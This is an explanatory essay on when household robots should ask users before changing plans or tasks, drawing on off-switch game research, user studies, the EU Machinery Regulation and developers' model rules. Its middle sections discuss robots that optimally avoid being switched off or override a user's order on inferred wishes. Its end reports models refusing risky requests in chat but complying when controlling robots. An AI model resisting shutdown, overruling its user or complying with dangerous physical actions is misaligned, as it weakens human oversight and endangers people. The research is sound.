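A robot that asks about every mismatch changes nothing without the user's approval. Asking every time suits the robot's first days in a home, when nobody has tested its priors and it learns about the household from each answer. It also suits places where one wrong record can do serious harm, such as a hospital ward where a robot delivers medicines.

A robot can correct its records and repair its plans on its own, and ask the user only before changing the task. The user set the result and the conditions, so the user should decide whether to change them. Few people care about details of the plan, such as which cupboard the robot opens first. This policy depends on the plan-or-task test, which misses conditions the user didn't state.

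A robot that acts and reports would bring the red mug and say, "The blue mug wasn't on the counter or in the dishwasher, so I brought this one. Shall I take it back?" Nobody has to wait for an answer, and people can often judge a mug in front of them faster than a description of one. But the user must be able to reverse the change. The red mug can go back on the shelf until somebody pours coffee into it, but the robot can't recover milk it has poured down the sink. The user also has to notice the mistake, which customers of Terashima and colleagues' robot waiter often failed to do.

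A user can give the robot standing permission for a whole class of changes, for example "for my own drinks, any clean mug from the shelf will do". The user decides once, at a convenient time, and the robot then acts within that permission. But the user decides before knowing the circumstances, so the permission needs limits on whom it covers and how long it lasts.

### One day with 40 mismatches

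An invented day shows how the policies differ. All its numbers are illustrative. The robot finds 40 mismatches:

- 24 concern objects that no current errand needs, so they call only for belief updates.
- 10 call for plan repair. In one of these, the robot would break an unstated condition by moving a phone that its owner wants left alone.
- 6 leave no way to do the task as stated. The user would accept the robot's proposed change in four cases and reject it in two.

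The user takes five minutes to answer each question and answers correctly. An errand waits only if the question concerns its plan or result. The standing permissions cover four of the six task changes, including one the user doesn't want that day.

The last three columns show the day's total penalty, counting 3 for each question (including the wait) and 2, 10 or 50 for each unwanted change.

| Policy | Questions | Minutes of waiting | Unwanted changes | Total at 2 | Total at 10 | Total at 50 |
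|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ask about every mismatch | 40 | 80 | 0 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| ask only before task changes | 6 | 30 | 1 | 20 | 28 | 68 |
| act and report | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 30 | 150 |
| standing permissions | 2 | 10 | 2 | 10 | 26 | 106 |

Of the four policies, acting and reporting has the lowest total if an unwanted change counts for less than 6, standing permissions from 6 to 12, asking before task changes from 12 to 102, and asking about everything above 102. When the robot asks about everything, the 24 questions about records add 72 to the total and prevent no unwanted changes. A robot that asked about plan repairs and task changes but not about records would have a total of 48, the lowest of all if an unwanted change counts for more than 30.

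The table's figures also depend on the user giving the fortieth question as much attention as the first. If the user approves more than a third of the proposals without reading them, the robot that asks about everything will make more than one unwanted change on average, which is a worse result than asking six questions that the user reads.

In a real home, an unwanted change does more harm with some objects than with others. The same robot could move a cushion and then report it, handle mugs under a standing permission, and ask before touching anything in the medicine cabinet.

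### Doubt as a reason to defer

The table treats deference as a practical trade-off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017) looked for a deeper reason to defer in *The Off-Switch Game*, a mathematical model of a robot that a person can switch off. The robot is uncertain of an action's value to the person, U. It can take the action, switch itself off (which has a value of 0), or wait and let the person decide.

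If the robot acts at once, the expected value is E[U]. If it waits, a person who knows U will allow the action when U is positive and stop it when U is negative, so the expected value is E[max(U, 0)]. This is never lower than E[U] or 0, and it is higher than both whenever the robot thinks U could be positive or negative. So a robot that wants only what is good for the user has a reason to leave the off switch alone, as long as it has some doubt about what the user wants.

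Suppose an acceptable mug is worth 4 to the user, an unacceptable one −6, and no mug 0. The robot estimates a 0.7 probability that the red mug is acceptable.

- If it delivers the mug, the expected value is 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1.0.
- If it lets the user decide, the expected value is 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, because the user turns down an unacceptable mug.

The gain of 1.8 comes entirely from the robot's uncertainty. It falls to 0.3 when the probability is 0.95, and to zero when the robot is certain.

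The result assumes that the user knows what the mug is worth, that waiting loses nothing, and that the robot's probabilities are sound. The act-or-ask threshold already accounts for losses from waiting. If the user gives the wrong answer a fraction e of the time, letting the user decide is worth 2.8 − 4.6e, which is still better than acting when e is below 0.39. For the robot that is 95% sure, the limit falls to about 0.07. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli et al., 2017) describes this trade-off in its summary of the game, where the robot's obedience depends on its own uncertainty and on the person's rationality.

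The assumption of sound probabilities is the hardest to meet. A robot that is wrongly certain has no reason to defer, and Pathak and Krishna's tests showed that a model's stated confidence can be unreliable. For actions that matter, it is safer to program a rule that requires the robot to ask than to rely on the model's own uncertainty to make it defer.

### Serving a user who makes mistakes

Milli and colleagues ask whether a robot should follow an order when the person who gave it may have chosen badly. In their model, the robot learns what the person wants from the person's orders. They show that if the person isn't perfectly rational, a robot that infers the person's wishes and acts on them can do better than one that follows each order literally, though obeying is best if the person never errs.

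Suppose the user wants the blue mug on nine mornings out of ten and the red one on the tenth, but is half asleep and names the wrong mug one time in five. A robot that always brings the mug the user names will bring the right one on 80% of mornings.

When a robot that infers wishes hears "red", it calculates a 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 chance that the user wants blue and misspoke, and a 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 chance that the user wants red. A slip is therefore 69% likely, so the robot brings the blue mug. It also brings the blue mug when it hears "blue", so it is right on the 90% of mornings when the user wants blue.

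The robot with the higher score brings the blue mug every day, whatever the user says, and fails every morning when the user really wants the red one. The calculation doesn't include the value of being in charge of one's own kitchen, so an owner might reasonably prefer a robot that is wrong more often but listens.

It also works badly if the robot's model of the user leaves something out. Suppose that when guests are staying, the user wants the red mug on seven mornings out of ten, but the robot's model doesn't include guests. When the robot hears "red", it still calculates a 69% chance of a slip, although the true figure is about 10%. It keeps bringing the blue mug and is right on 30% of mornings, while the obedient robot is right on 80%. Milli and colleagues likewise find that a robot with a wrong model sometimes does better by deferring, and they propose a method for choosing between active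 assistance and plain obedience.

In their model, the robot can't ask questions. If it asked "Did you say the red one?" whenever it heard "red", then on ordinary days it would ask on about one morning in four and bring the right mug on 98% of mornings. It would be wrong only when the user says "blue" by mistake. With guests in the house, it would ask more often and be right on 86% of mornings, even though its own model is as wrong as before. So the robot can use what it has inferred to decide when to check an order, without overruling the order.

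### When only the robot has seen the counter

In both models, the person knows everything that matters about the action. The user at the desk still believes that the mug is on the counter, but the robot has seen that the counter is empty.

Suppose the robot is heading for the dishwasher to look for a mug when the user calls out, "Stop, it's on the counter." The counter is actually empty, and the chance that the mug is in the dishwasher is 0.5. If opening the dishwasher counts as −1 and finding the mug in it as +10, opening it has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. But the user is 90% sure that the mug is on the counter, in which case opening the dishwasher would be worth −1. From the user's side, the expected value is 0.1 × 4 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.5. Stopping the robot is rational given what the user believes, but it is a mistake because the counter is empty.

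Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) extended the off-switch game to such cases in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. They found that a robot that shares the person's goals and plays optimally will sometimes avoid being switched off, even when the person is perfectly rational, because the person has incomplete information. Letting the two communicate never lowers the best value they can expect to achieve together. However, limited communication can make the robot defer less often, so a designer can't assume that more communication will make it more obedient.

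A household robot can tell the user far more than a single signal could. It can say, "The counter is empty, so I'm going to look in the dishwasher," and show a photograph. A user who knows this has no reason to say stop. If the user says stop anyway, the robot should stop, because the user may know something it doesn't. For example, the user may have put the mug behind the cereal box a minute ago. An objection from someone who lives in the house is evidence about where things are, so the robot has good reason to look at the counter again.

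When a robot asks the user to decide something, it should include the fact that the decision depends on. If it only asks "Shall I open the dishwasher?", it leaves the decision to the user but withholds that fact, so it could defer every time and still lead the user to the wrong answer.

### What people say about robot autonomy

People rarely want a robot to decide everything itself or to ask about everything. For *Towards Natural Language Environment* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues had 52 people from one college clean a virtual flat in groups of four, with one person playing the human and three playing robots. In interviews afterwards, several participants wanted robots to do routine jobs without asking but to ask about unfamiliar ones. A few wanted robots to do everything alone unless they got stuck. Many wanted a robot to start with little freedom and gain more as it learned their habits.

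Some answers concern cases near the boundary between changing a plan and changing a task. One participant didn't care about the details as long as they made the final decision. Another said, "The robot can offer suggestions, but it shouldn't make decisions for me." A third worried that a robot would move things they were still using. That worry applies to the unwanted plan repair in the invented day, which a robot that asks only before task changes would make without asking.

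The people playing robots made similar distinctions. Those playing the robots with arms put toys away on 17 occasions without consulting anyone, since it was obvious what a toy was and where it went. With rubbish, they relied partly on others' input on 5 of 21 occasions, and the person playing the cleaning robot did so on 5 of 9. Liu and colleagues explain that someone sometimes had to confirm that an object was rubbish. Throwing something away is hard to undo, and only its owner knows whether it still has a use.

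Liu and colleagues also report a gap between what people said and what they did. Most participants said they wanted to stay in charge, but the robots led more of the conversations about who should do what, at 5.3 per session compared with 4.2 for the human. The difference is less striking because each session had three robots, so each robot led about 1.8 conversations, fewer than half as many as the human did. The recordings better support another observation, that most users began by controlling everything and handed over more as the robots completed jobs.

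The flat ended up cleaner when robots led. Participants finished the whole job in all five sessions that the robots dominated, compared with one of the three that the human dominated. With 13 sessions in all, this could easily be chance. The "robots" were also people, with a person's understanding of what counts as tidy, so the study is better evidence about the autonomy people would grant a very capable helper than about the machines they can buy.

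The survey *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025) found that people wanted more involvement in household tasks they rated as riskier. But risk didn't explain all their preferences. The two most popular kinds of robot were fully autonomous ones and ones that users program themselves. A user-programmed robot resembles one with standing permissions, because the user makes the decisions beforehand and then leaves it to work. People who disliked having an outsider steer the robot remotely mentioned privacy concerns, such as a stranger reading the address on a parcel.

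Participants in *REX* (2024), a study of how robots should repair failures, wanted the robot to go ahead with a repair if the consequences were minor and to hold back if they were significant. If the robot detected a safety risk, they wanted it to tell them and let them choose what to do next. They also saw some benefit in repairs that only partly met a request, so they might have welcomed the offer of a red mug in place of a blue one.

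Derner mentions a user study that seems to favour bolder robots, *Should Robots Comply with Our Instructions or Intentions?* by Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026). In Derner's summary, people prefer a robot that tries something to one that refuses, which Derner takes as a reason to think about how heavily to penalize refusals. The finding is evidence against giving up when the robot finds the counter empty. It is weaker evidence for bringing the red mug without asking, because the robot could instead search the dishwasher, which is also trying something, or ask a question, which is not a refusal.

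The right amount of initiative may also depend on the person. In *When May I Help You?* (2026), groups worked with a robot in an escape room, a game in which players solve puzzles to get out. People who were likely to feel uncomfortable, such as those who had never used a robot or played such a game, tended to prefer a robot that took the lead, and they rated it as more competent. People at ease tended to prefer one that waited for them. Someone newly home from hospital might want a robot that takes charge but find it irritating a month later. A household therefore needs an easy way to change how much initiative the robot takes after the first day.

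### Acting without any request

All four policies start from a request. Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, argue that giving instructions is itself a burden and that a good helper notices what needs doing. They distinguish three levels. A reactive robot knows the user's goal and how the user will act. A collaborating robot knows the goal but has to work out how the user will reach it. At the highest level, the robot knows neither and uses past behaviour to infer what the user needs.

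They measure whether such a robot is any use by comparing the day with the robot to the same day without it:

net benefit = ΔV − ΔC

Here ΔV is the change in the value of the goals achieved, and ΔC is the change in the effort they take, for the robot and the user combined. A robot saves effort if it makes coffee before the user gets up, but adds effort if it puts away a saucepan the user was about to need, because the user has to fetch it again.

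If a correct action saves the user effort s and a wrong one takes effort u to undo, the robot should act without asking only if its probability of being right is above u/(s + u). For example, if fetching a mug saves the user three minutes and clearing up after an unwanted one takes ten, the robot has to be right about 77% of the time just to break even.

Earlier methods for this highest level often looked good because they were tested on recordings of people's routines, which can't change in response to the robot. In a real home, the user sees that the coffee is ready and does something else, so the robot bases its next prediction on a routine the user is no longer following. When Patel and Chernova replaced the recording with a simulated user who adapts to the robot, the earlier methods did far worse, and some created more work than they saved. Patel and Chernova's own method, GAP, which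 learns the user's goals by watching, held up much better. The simulated user was a language model, so how real households would react to this kind of help is still unknown.

The plan-or-task test also can't protect the user when the robot helps unprompted, because the user hasn't asked for any result. The robot chooses both the goal and the plan, so it could never discover that it had changed the task. Of the four policies, asking before task changes therefore can't help. The household can still rely on standing permissions for what the robot may start by itself, or have it promptly report actions that are easy to undo.

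### The law and the developers' rules

The European Union's Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 applies from 20 January 2027. If a machine works with some autonomy and its behaviour evolves by itself, its control system must not make it perform "actions beyond its defined task and movement space". It must be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe, and the manufacturer must provide for a record of safety-related decisions.

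The regulation covers robots, including those in factories and warehouses. It is less clear whether it covers home robots, because it excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under the EU's separate rules for electrical or radio equipment. A court or regulator might decide either way on whether that exclusion applies to a robot that does housework.

The regulation is about safety, and it also uses "task" in a different sense, to mean the job the manufacturer designed the machine to do, such as fetching and carrying things indoors. The rule would hardly apply to a robot that brings the red mug instead of the blue one, because it is still fetching and carrying. It would matter if the robot taught itself to use the stove. The law therefore limits the kinds of work the machine may do and leaves the individual errand to the manufacturer and the user.

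Developers of language models have published rules that fit the errand more closely. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, gained a section in 2025 on models that work for long periods without supervision. Such a model should act within a scope agreed with the user, which gives it ongoing permission for a limited time. The scope covers which intermediate goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when the model has to check back or stop.

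Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models asks the model to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Its standards for professional conduct include staying within what the model has been asked and authorized to do. If the model can't find a way to do a task as specified, it may simply report that. The constitution says that waiting for a person during a long task can waste a lot of time, so the model should look for ways to keep working, such as posing a question while it carries on or making choices that are easy to reverse. It should take special care before doing anything destructive. Under this guidance, the robot with the mug would search the dishwasher while it waits for an answer about the red mug.

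Neither document has rules specifically for robots. Both describe how a company's models should behave in general, so in principle the same standards apply when a developer connects a model to a robot arm. In practice, the model may behave differently. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) compared how often models refused risky requests in text and when controlling a simulated robot. In text, they refused 73% of requests when the wording came from a user and 84% when the text described a robot's situation. When controlling the robot, they refused between 18% and 25%, depending on the method of control.

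Missing information doesn't explain the drop, because the models had the same list of objects in both settings. In text, they refused requests involving a burner, a toaster and a brick in 51, 53 and 68 of 70 samples, respectively. Under one form of robot control, they refused none. The pattern held on a physical robot, where six models refused in 18% of 612 trials, compared with 72% of requests in text. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text, but neither it nor GPT-6 Sol refused in any of their 201 trials on the physical robot.

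These tests concern dangerous requests, not substitutions, and a model might keep to the scope of an errand better or worse than it keeps to safety rules. To find out, a manufacturer has to put the model in control of the robot, take the blue mug off the counter, and see what the robot brings. It can't find out by asking the model in a chat window whether it would bring the red mug instead.
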